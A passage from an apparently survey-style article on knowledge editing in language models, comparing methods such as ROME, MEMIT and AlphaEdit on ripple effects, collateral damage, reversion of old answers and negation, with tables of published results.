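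Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed AlphaEdit to keep long series of edits from damaging the model's other knowledge. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find directions in which these keys have almost no component. AlphaEdit restricts each update to those directions, so the layer's outputs for the sampled keys barely change. After 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA-3 8B, the model passed the basic test of the new fact in 98.9 percent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. With paraphrased prompts, the figures were 94.2 and 64.7 percent.

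Those tests did not measure the consequences of an edit, and the protection may make some of them harder to update. If AlphaEdit protects the key (0.6, 0.8) in the example, and we ignore an extra term that keeps updates small, the value at that key no longer moves, but the value at the unprotected key (0, 1) now shifts by (0.75, −0.75). The protected sample represents the model's old knowledge but does not mark which facts should change with the edit. If one of those facts depends on a protected key, AlphaEdit protects it as firmly as an unrelated fact.

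### Same subject or same relation

If an edit acts through the subject's key, it should interfere with other questions about that subject much more than with the same question about other subjects. Ye and colleagues measured both kinds of interference. In one case, the edit changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is" tests the same subject, and "Max Mosley originates from" tests the same relation. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the edited model gave the edit's new object (here, "Philadelphia") a higher probability than the correct answer, so lower is better.

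| | Llama-3.1-8B: same subject | Llama-3.1-8B: same relation | Mistral-7B: same subject | Mistral-7B: same relation | Qwen3.5-9B: same subject | Qwen3.5-9B: same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 75.3 | 18.6 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 67.3 | 18.4 |
| MEND | 26.0 | 60.1 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 84.4 |
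| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |

MEMIT raised the rate by 68 to 71 percentage points for the same subject, but by only 5 to 8 points for the same relation. Ye and colleagues argue that the edit fits two rules, giving the new object when asked this question about Spike Hughes or giving it whenever his name appears. A key without the relation makes the broader rule easy to learn. This also helps explain why ROME did so badly in RippleEdits on other facts about the edited subject, such as the name of Prince's mother.

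The figures overstate how often the model would write the wrong word, because they count an error whenever "Philadelphia" is more likely than "musician", even if a third word is more likely than either. The key determines which questions the edit affects, but the size of the new value also affects how badly the edit distorts the answers. Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT usually searches for the new hidden state in large steps, which push it far outside the range of normal hidden states. When they used more, smaller steps, the interference fell on all their measures.

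Shi's results for AlphaEdit show the same mechanism causing the opposite failure, where an edit should have an effect but doesn't. Suppose an edit places Rome in Spain. The answer to "Which country contains the city where the Colosseum stands?" should now be Spain, but Rome doesn't appear in the question. Shi sorted two-hop questions by which of the two facts the edit had changed. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

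| Edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first, whose subject the question names | 58 | 30 | 39 |
| The second, whose subject is the unnamed bridge entity | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 2 |

AlphaEdit changes weights in early layers. In those layers, no token in the question about the Colosseum has a key close to the one for "Rome", so the edit is hardly active. The model may well form a representation of Rome in later layers, but that is too late to activate the edit.

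The narrow key also helps preserve facts about other subjects. AlphaEdit preserved 93 to 99 percent of correct answers about the same relation for those subjects, while plain fine-tuning preserved only 26 to 42 percent.

If the layer is the problem, editing a later layer should more often affect questions that don't name the edited subject. He et al. found a small effect of this kind with ROME on GPT-J. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 raised accuracy from 3.9 to 10.0 percent when the edited subject was the bridge entity. But accuracy on reworded direct questions about the edited fact fell from 79.7 to 28.1 percent. They suspect that rephrasing a question changes the subject's key more in later layers, so it no longer matches the key ROME used.

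### Does a lookup edit show that the model stores lookups?

Results from these methods fit well with the view that a model stores facts in isolation, like independent entries in a table. ROME changes a fact by changing one key-value pair. In GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the original one for 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts, while its accuracy on similar subjects fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 percent. Reversed facts need separate edits, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as an example. When MEMIT edited facts with two different relations together, its performance was close to the average for the two relations edited separately.

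ROME writes a lookup keyed to the subject, however the model itself stores the fact. The edit changes a layer's output only in proportion to how much the layer's input overlaps with the subject's key. A prompt that starts "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't contain Tim Cook's name, so an edit to Tim Cook's key barely changes the output. This would be true even if the model used one shared representation to get from Tim Cook to Apple and from Apple to Tim Cook. The failure to reverse therefore comes from the edit and is little evidence of how the model stores facts.

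The MEND results in Ye and colleagues' table support the same conclusion. MEND does not take a key from the subject's name, and on the same three models it interfered more with facts that shared the edited fact's relation than with facts that shared its subject. If the pattern of interference reflected only how a model stores facts, it should not reverse when the editing method changes.

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that the model stores facts in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Causal tracing had picked out this location, and edits there worked best on average.

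In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the argument one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and traced each one to find the layers that mattered most for it. Then they edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range changed them.

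One weakness of this test is that ROME averaged more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice explained much less of the variation in these experiments, 58.5 percent on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main results also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another method of localisation, although all the tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

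Causal tracing may still correctly show where information flows in an unedited model. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the subject's last token matters, and that token remains a better place to edit than others. But they argue that finding where a model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where an edit can change the model's answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

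This gives us less reason to infer from a successful lookup edit that the model stores the fact as a lookup. It also makes the surface-edit account more plausible, though it doesn't show that the model's knowledge is connected. If an edit at layer 6 can override a fact that the model retrieves at layer 18, the weights that produced "Paris" may still be intact, and a prompt that weakens the override could bring the old answer back.

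## Which other facts move: gradient similarity and damaged geometry

A ROME edit affects any fact whose key overlaps with the edited fact's key, whether or not that fact follows from the edit. Researchers have looked for more general ways to predict which facts will move. *ChainEdit* (2025) divides this work into studies of harmful changes to irrelevant facts and studies of the changes that should happen. The harmful changes are more likely when the model represents the irrelevant fact and the edited fact similarly. To choose between the three explanations, we need to know how much these two sets of facts overlap.

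### Gradient similarity

The gradient of a fact is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the probability of its answer fastest. Qin and colleagues proposed that two facts with similar gradients depend on similar weights, and so should respond alike to an edit. For example, one fact might be that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States, and the other that DiCaprio speaks English. If *g₁* and *g₂* are their gradients, the measure, called GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between them:

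*GradSim = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)*

If an update moves the weights a small distance *ε* along *g₁*, the probability of the second answer changes by about *ε(g₁ · g₂)*. It rises with the probability of the first if the product is positive, falls if it is negative, and barely changes if it is near zero. This is only a rough guide to real edits, since ROME and MEMIT don't just take a small step along a gradient. The definition also uses the original answers, so a high score suggests that weakening "United States" will weaken "English" too, but not that "Arabic" will replace "English" if the edit makes DiCaprio Syrian.

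Qin and colleagues compared GradSim with the results of ROME and MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, using RippleEdits questions. They measured how often the edited model gave the correct new answer in 50 samples, and how much the edit raised that answer's probability. The linear correlation with GradSim was positive in every case and reached 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the relationship within each is weak.

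They found no significant correlation for facts that an edit should leave alone, and they take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. But the result also fits poorly with their explanation, because if similar gradients indicate shared weights, they should predict damage as well as useful updates.

They also studied three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities of the new object in the plain and negated sentences rose almost in step.
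- **Over-ripple.** The edited model answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. For the language question, "Syria" had a much higher GradSim with the edit than "Arabic" did.
- **Cross-language transfer.** In Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, an edit made in one language rarely changed the answer in the other. Most GradSim scores between the two versions of a fact were close to zero.

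Qin and colleagues link these failures to low GradSim, but the scores in the negation case were very high. A sentence and its negation seem to share weights, so an edit shifts their probabilities in the same direction when logic requires opposite directions. In the cross-language case, the two sentences state the same fact, but their gradients hardly overlap.

Over-ripple can also inflate scores on questions whose answer appears in the edit itself. Such questions make up 31.9 percent of the RippleEdits questions that Liu and colleagues examined.

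### Similarity of hidden states

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed CLaRE, a measure that needs less computation because it uses no gradients. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each fact's subject, about a third of the way up the model, and computes the cosine similarity between two facts' states. A stored gradient is as large as the model, whereas a hidden state is a few kilobytes, so they could compare all pairs among 11,427 facts.

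To test CLaRE, they took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how far the model's output for the other shifted. They used five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each measure, the table shows the range across editors of its rank correlation with the size of the shift.

| Model | Measure of the shift | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
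| GPT-2 XL | Probability of the original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | All output scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Probability of the original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | All output scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Probability of the original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | All output scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE's correlations were 62.2 percent higher on average. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which may have made these correlations higher than random pairs would. In their separate comparison of layers, CLaRE's correlations for Llama 3 were lower, between 0.62 and 0.71 for the shift in all output scores.

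Unlike Qin and colleagues, they found that GradSim predicts changes in facts outside the edit, though only moderately. One possible reason is that they measured the size of each change regardless of direction, whereas rises and falls could cancel out in Qin and colleagues' test.

For the same reason, CLaRE doesn't measure whether a change is correct. A model that updated DiCaprio's language to Arabic and one that replaced it with nonsense could show the same shift. The score also can't always distinguish a consequence of the edit from an unrelated fact. A transformer reads from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the name is identical in "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in". Both facts therefore get a CLaRE score of 1 with "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of", although changing his citizenship shouldn't change his birthplace.

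Many high-scoring pairs join facts about different subjects. Baser and colleagues found that shifts were small below a score of about 0.7 and grew sharply above it. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about 11 percent of the collection. One cluster of closely overlapping facts covered 397 subjects, and 88 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects.

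A high score still doesn't guarantee that editing one fact will shift the other. In GPT-2 XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden scored 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the probability of "Stockholm" by only about 7 percent. Baser and colleagues describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk and note that their evidence is correlational.

### Wanted and unwanted changes

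Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of change after the same edits. For each edit request they took from RippleEdits, they built one set of related facts that should change and another of related facts that should stay the same, such as a person's nationality after an edit to their team.

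The wanted ripple rate is the share of the first set for which the edited model gives the correct new answer. The unwanted ripple rate is the share of the second set that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards. The results for GPT-J, in percent, include PMET, which refines MEMIT, and GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to help the edit spread.

| Editor | Wanted ripples | Unwanted ripples |
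|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 |

On average, the editing methods broke facts they should have preserved about as often as they updated facts they should have changed. AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted changes, even though it is designed to protect the keys of a sample of old facts. Those keys come mainly from other subjects, so protecting them does little to preserve other facts about the edited subject.

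Huang and colleagues wrote their own test facts, using logical rules and prompts to a language model, so the wanted rate of 62.5 percent is not a RippleEdits score. On RippleEdits questions, *SUIT* (2025) reports much lower figures for 100 edits about popular entities. AlphaEdit scored 21.0 percent on logical generalization, 48.2 on Compositionality I and zero on Compositionality II, while MEMIT scored 18.8, 25.6 and zero. The rates in the table are therefore more useful for comparing wanted with unwanted changes than for judging how well editors propagate facts in general.

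Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits by three measures of the unedited model:

- **Key-space coupling** is the cosine between the keys of the edited fact and a related fact at the edited layer.
- **Pre-trained entanglement** is the cosine between the two facts' gradients, as in GradSim, but only for the weights of the edited layer.
- **Local neighborhood sensitivity** measures how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster together. It is 1 divided by their mean squared distance from their average.

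Wanted ripples were most common when key coupling was moderate and could become less common when coupling was strong, particularly if the related facts needed different new answers. Unwanted ripples increased steadily with coupling. Higher entanglement was associated with more wanted ripples for most editors, but its association with unwanted ripples was weaker. The clearest sign of damage was a dense cluster of preserved facts, which was associated with more unwanted ripples and no comparable increase in wanted ones.

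The algebra of a single MLP layer suggests why keys and gradients behave differently. If only one token matters, the gradient for the layer's second matrix is *ukᵀ*, where *k* is the token's key and *u* is the direction in which the layer's output must move to make the answer more likely. The cosine between two such gradients is

*cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(k₁, k₂)*

For example, if the key cosine is 0.8 and the output cosine is 0.5, the gradient similarity is 0.4. Overlapping keys are enough for an edit to one fact to disturb the other, but the gradients are similar only if the two answers also need similar changes to the layer's output. This could explain why entanglement tracks useful updates better than damage, although the calculation is more complicated for real prompts, which contain several tokens.

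Huang and colleagues warn that these patterns are correlational, because they measured existing neighbourhoods and did not randomly vary their structure. Facts in dense clusters, for instance, might be fragile for some other reason.

### Representation shattering

We rarely know which facts a model trained on ordinary text has inferred and which it has memorised. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing a small world and training a two-layer transformer on it from scratch.

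The world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, an entity has eight relations, which point to its first, second, third and fourth neighbours in both directions. The training data consists of random walks around the rings, written as alternating entities and relations.

Many facts in this world imply others. If entity 9 is next clockwise from entity 5, then entity 5 is next anticlockwise from entity 9. Nishi and colleagues left one direction of many such pairs out of the training data, along with some combinations of two relations. The model recalled between 94 and 99 percent of the facts it had seen, depending on the ring. It was just as accurate on the missing reverse facts and scored between 79 and 94 percent on new combinations of relations, so it had learned more than a list of the facts in its training data.

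The hidden states matched this structure. When Nishi and colleagues fixed one relation, varied the entity, and plotted the second attention layer's outputs in a few dimensions, the points formed a ring with the entities in the right order.

They then used ROME to change single facts, and measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. If *D* is the table of distances in the unedited model and *D′* is the table in the edited one, the distortion is

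*R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖*

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They call a large distortion *representation shattering*.

Even edits that corrected a mistake in the model reduced its recall by about 22 percentage points on average. Across these edits, the distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy loss. For edits that inserted a false fact, the damage depended on the distance around the ring between the old object and the new one. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points.

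| Distance from old to new object | Edited ring | Ring ROME was told to preserve | Third ring | Distortion in the edited ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 | 27.9 |

The other two rings were damaged almost as much as the edited one, although the edit implies nothing about them. One changed fact also has too few consequences among 2,048 entities for correct updates alone to explain a loss this large.

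Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry, which would make the distortion a likely cause of the errors, though they don't claim proof. But a longer move may also require a larger change to the weights, which could distort the ring and, independently, reduce accuracy. The comparison between editors also gives some reason for caution, because at distance 4 AlphaEdit produced a distortion of 7.7, just over a quarter of ROME's, but recall in the edited ring still fell by 63 points.

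The toy model probably exaggerates the damage too. Its hidden states have only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, and ROME had just one suitable layer to edit. In the much larger GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit lowered accuracy on similar subjects by only about three points.

In a more realistic test, Nishi and colleagues used the months of the year, which form a ring in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to insert false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The answers were one, two or three months too early, depending on the version of the test, and each version used 36 edits. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell.

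The ring also became more distorted with larger errors in Mamba 2.8B, a non-transformer language model. The researchers did not test its reasoning because it had not been trained to follow instructions. A third check used ROME to move 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's representation caused only about 15 percent more distortion than moving it to the closest one. These checks support the link between the size of a change and distortion, but only the Llama test connects distortion to lost ability, and only after dozens of edits.

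### Shared storage and inferential connection

Such widespread collateral damage counts against the idea that each fact has its own separate weights. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, explain why overlap is hard to avoid. A layer can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. To represent more facts than that, it has to use directions that partly overlap, which is called *superposition*.

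Hu and colleagues extended ROME's formula to a series of edits, whose disturbances to an unedited fact add up. The total is sure to be zero only if the fact's key has no overlap with any edited key. They compared 128 facts in eleven models and found overlaps in every layer of every model. Most overlaps were close to zero, and they were generally weaker in larger models.

A few overlaps were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap was 1.00 for the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for the developers of Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these facts as closely related, but a simpler explanation is that the overlap may reflect only the "ovsky" in the two surnames or the final "1" in the two version numbers. GPT-J's first MLP layer processes a token before attention has added anything from the rest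 of the name, so any two names that end in the same token have the same key there. Hu and colleagues also predict that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would change Bukovsky's too. This follows from the algebra for an edit to the first layer, but they didn't test it, and ROME normally edits GPT-J at a later layer.

Whatever the cause, nothing about Bukovsky follows from a fact about Mayakovsky. Collateral damage is therefore compatible with a version of the isolated-facts account in which the lookups share weights but the model never uses one fact to derive another.

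A model can infer one fact from another without storing both in the same weights. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model can retrieve "Rome" and then "Italy" using entirely different weights, as long as the first result reaches the second lookup. Low gradient similarity between a fact and its consequence may explain why an edit fails to spread directly from one to the other, but it doesn't show that the model can't compute the consequence.

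Before it was edited, Nishi and colleagues' toy model could infer facts it had never seen, so its knowledge was connected. A single edit damaged that ability instead of extending it to the new fact. The missed-connection account assumes that a model can still draw consequences after an edit, but an edit can also fail because it damages that ability.

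## When the old answer returns: tests for surface edits

If the surface-edit account is right and the old fact survives an edit, it should be possible to make the model give its old answer again.

### Bringing the old answer back

Xie and colleagues put their definition of a superficial edit in formal terms. Let *f′* be the edited model, *o* the old object, *o∗* the new one, *x* a prompt that asks for the edited fact, and *a* some text placed in front of it. Both of these must hold:

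*f′(x) = o∗* and *f′(a ⊕ x) = o*

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other. Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of added text. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, they would be:

- **Wikipedia:** up to three sentences from the Wikipedia summary of Paris.
- **Repetition:** the word "Paris", several times over.
- **Question:** "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

They tested seven editors on three models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table shows what percentage of the time LLaMA3 returned to the old answer for selected facts from CounterFact, a standard collection of made-up edits. r-ROME is a revised version of ROME.

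| Editor | Wikipedia | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Almost all of these edits looked successful without the added text. AlphaEdit, for example, made the new object more likely than the old one in every case, but with the Wikipedia summary added, the model went back to the old object in 72.5 percent of cases. Across all the models, collections of facts and kinds of text, AlphaEdit's reversion rate ranged from 23 to 73 percent.

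Xie and colleagues started with facts that the unedited model knew, edited them with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept the cases in which the added text brought the old answer back. The reversion rates therefore don't estimate how often edits fail in general. If every case had to revert under at least one of those three editors, their rates must average at least 33 percent. They average 36 percent in the question column, so for these editors that column shows little beyond the effect of the selection. The rates for AlphaEdit and PMET are more informative because neither editor was used to select the cases, but they still come from cases in which another edit had failed.

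### How the old answer reaches the output

Xie and colleagues ran the same edited model with and without the added text to find out what the text does inside the model. They then used activation patching to copy single hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it.

Copying an early-layer state at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. Copying a late-layer state at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

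In the early layers, the new object scored lower under the logit lens at the end of the subject's name when the added text was present, for example in layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3. It still ranked above the old object in these layers. In the Eiffel Tower example, the added text would lower the score of "Rome" at the end of the tower's name, but "Rome" would still rank above "Paris".

The old answer, "Paris", would emerge later, at the end of the prompt. There, the MLP layers tended to lower its probability, while certain late attention layers raised it. When Xie and colleagues set the output of those attention layers to zero and repeated the patching, the old answer no longer became more probable than the new one.

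To find the attention heads responsible, they then selected those whose output, read with the logit lens, gave the old object a probability above 0.1, and switched them off while the added text was in the prompt. In LLaMA3 edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. Across the three models, each edited with ROME or MEMIT, the old answer's probability fell by between 16 and 25 percentage points. It was still more likely than the new one in every case, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

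The last step was to take the heads themselves apart. A head writes its result through an output matrix, and a technique called singular value decomposition splits that matrix into a set of fixed directions. The head's output *z* is then a weighted sum of those directions:

*z = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ*

The directions *uᵢ* (the left singular vectors) are the same for every prompt, while the coefficients *λᵢ* depend on the head's input. For each head, Xie and colleagues found the 5 percent of directions that contributed most to the old object, and used the logit lens to see which words they jointly promoted. For one head in layer 27 of LLaMA3 edited with ROME, the top five words included the old object in 64 percent of cases and the new object in 5 percent. For a head in layer 23, the figures were 6 and 0 percent. Removing the selected directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4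 to 52.8 percent, and removing the top 10 percent lowered it to 48.6 percent.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge. But they chose directions that contribute to the old object, so it's not surprising that these favour it over the new one. And because the coefficients depend on the input, a head that only copied the word "Paris" from the prompt could produce the same result.

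### Old knowledge or priming?

All three kinds of added text name the old object, and even an unedited model is more likely to produce a word it has just read. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this *contextual entrainment*. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting a single random word before a factual question raised the average probability of that word as the answer from 0.03 to 0.35 percent. When the added text was instead a similar fact about something else, such as "Japan is in Asia" before a question about Greece, the probability of the misleading answer rose from 0.5 to about 3 percent. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

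Liu and Chu (2026) found in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* that whole sentences also become more probable after appearing in the prompt, even if they are false. The effect appeared across 26 models but was weaker in larger ones.

Attention heads seem to be responsible for this copying too. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues identified 36 such heads among Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024. Turning them off lowered the misleading city's average rank among the possible next words from about 38th to about 1,290th, close to its rank when the prompt had not mentioned it.

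Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap between the copying heads for different kinds of fact than Niu and colleagues, who thought each kind had its own. They studied 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, including the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit. Intervening on a single set of 80 heads reduced copying about as well, on average, as using sets chosen for each relation separately. Heads that copy words on so many topics are unlikely to be where the model stores its facts about any one of them. Xie and colleagues don't report whether the heads they found still produce the old object when the prompt leaves it out, so some of those may be copying heads too.

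Priming alone probably doesn't explain why the old answer returns. In the experiments on unedited models, the misleading answer was usually far less likely than the right one, and in the test on capital cities, the right answer still ranked first on average. In the edited models, the old answer reached an average probability of more than 55 percent. The comparison is rough because Xie and colleagues selected cases that reverted and often used longer or more repetitive text. But something besides priming must be making the old answer more likely, either knowledge that survived the edit or an edited fact that is unusually easy to dislodge.

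A fairer test would offer the model both the old and new answers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and then gave the model multiple-choice questions that listed both. In some tests, a passage before the question supported the old answer, the new answer or a third answer that was not among the options. RLEdit and UltraEdit are editors designed for long series of edits. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the new answer.

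| | No passage | Passage for the old answer | Passage for the new answer | Passage for a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

With no passage, the results differed between editing methods. When asked to write the answer themselves, models edited with RLEdit gave the new answer 72.5 percent of the time, but they chose it in only 41.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions, not far above the unedited model's rate. UltraEdit shows the same pattern. We would expect this from an edit that makes the model produce a word without changing which answer it prefers. AlphaEdit's score hardly changed between the two formats, from 78.0 to 79.4 percent, so an edit can still work when the old answer is shown as an option.

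When a passage argued for the old answer, AlphaEdit's score fell to 5.9 percent, lower than the unedited model's. A passage supporting a third answer lowered the score much less, which suggests that the old answer has some special advantage. However, the model could not choose the third answer, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the advantage comes from knowledge that survived the edit.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts three times, first to the new answer, then to a false alternative, then back to the new answer. AlphaEdit scored 79.4 percent after the first round and 56.8 percent after the third. They attribute the drop to residues of earlier answers, but general damage from 3,000 edits could also explain some of it.

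The best evidence that old facts survive editing is that a mask can restore them without being given the old answers. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask over the weights that ROME and MEMIT edit. Applying it reversed 80 percent of the edits used to train it and more than 70 percent of edits it had not been trained on. The mask can't contain the old answers to facts outside its training data, so the model must still hold the information needed to produce them. The mask works by removing excessive attention in later layers, and Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it.

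### Adding "not" to the question

Another test checks whether the model has learned the new fact or only a link between a name and a word. After an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". It shouldn't give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not".

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, applied this test to nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They also reversed it, editing with negated sentences such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They made 2,000 edits per dataset with each method, in batches of 100. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the word from the edit ("English" in the example), as a range across the nine methods. Scores should be high in the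 first two columns and low in the last two.

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain question | Negated edit, negated question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98 | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 77–96 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78 | 59–74 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

On three of the datasets, most edited models gave the new word whether or not the question contained "not". In the last column, a model edited with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English would usually answer that it is. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a small, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier misidentify the object. In their view, editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the target word, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

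These methods are likely to produce such a shortcut. As with ROME, the key comes from the subject's name, so it barely depends on whether the sentence contains "is" or "is not". The search for a new value then favors any value that makes "English" more likely. This could also explain the negation failures that Qin and colleagues found.

Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their results for Wiki-Counterfact don't support this. After a plain edit, the models answered only 4 to 8 percent of that dataset's negated questions with the new word. Liu and colleagues take the lower success rate of ordinary edits on this dataset as a sign that forceful editing and attention to meaning are in conflict. But the lower success rate can't fully explain why the new word was so rare on negated questions, since the methods still succeeded on 65 to 78 percent of the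 plain questions.

More seriously, they don't report how the unedited model answered the negated questions. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues show that this baseline can be poor. They gave six open models pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", and checked whether the right answer scored higher than the wrong one. The models were right 92 to 97 percent of the time on the plain prompts, but only 45 to 58 percent on the negated ones, where guessing would give 50. The negation did shift the scores in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs, but attention in later layers then pushed them back towards the familiar association. Blocking that attention raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

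If an unedited model tends to write "French" after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", an edited model that writes "English" is treating the new fact the same way it treated the old one. On this reading, a high score in the third column would reflect a weakness of the model, not of the edit. The results in the fourth column are harder to explain this way, because the question is an ordinary one and the edit itself has produced the opposite of what it stated.

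Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama accepted it in 66 to 77 percent of cases on three datasets and 34 percent on MQuAKE, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted it in 17 to 47 percent. These scores may be somewhat too low because they leave out cases where the model answered "true" both before and after the edit. Llama's results are hard to explain if the edit only made the word "English" more likely, since the answer here is "true". But without a matching set of false statements, we can't tell whether the edited model had simply become more likely to say "true".

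### From surviving knowledge to ripple failures

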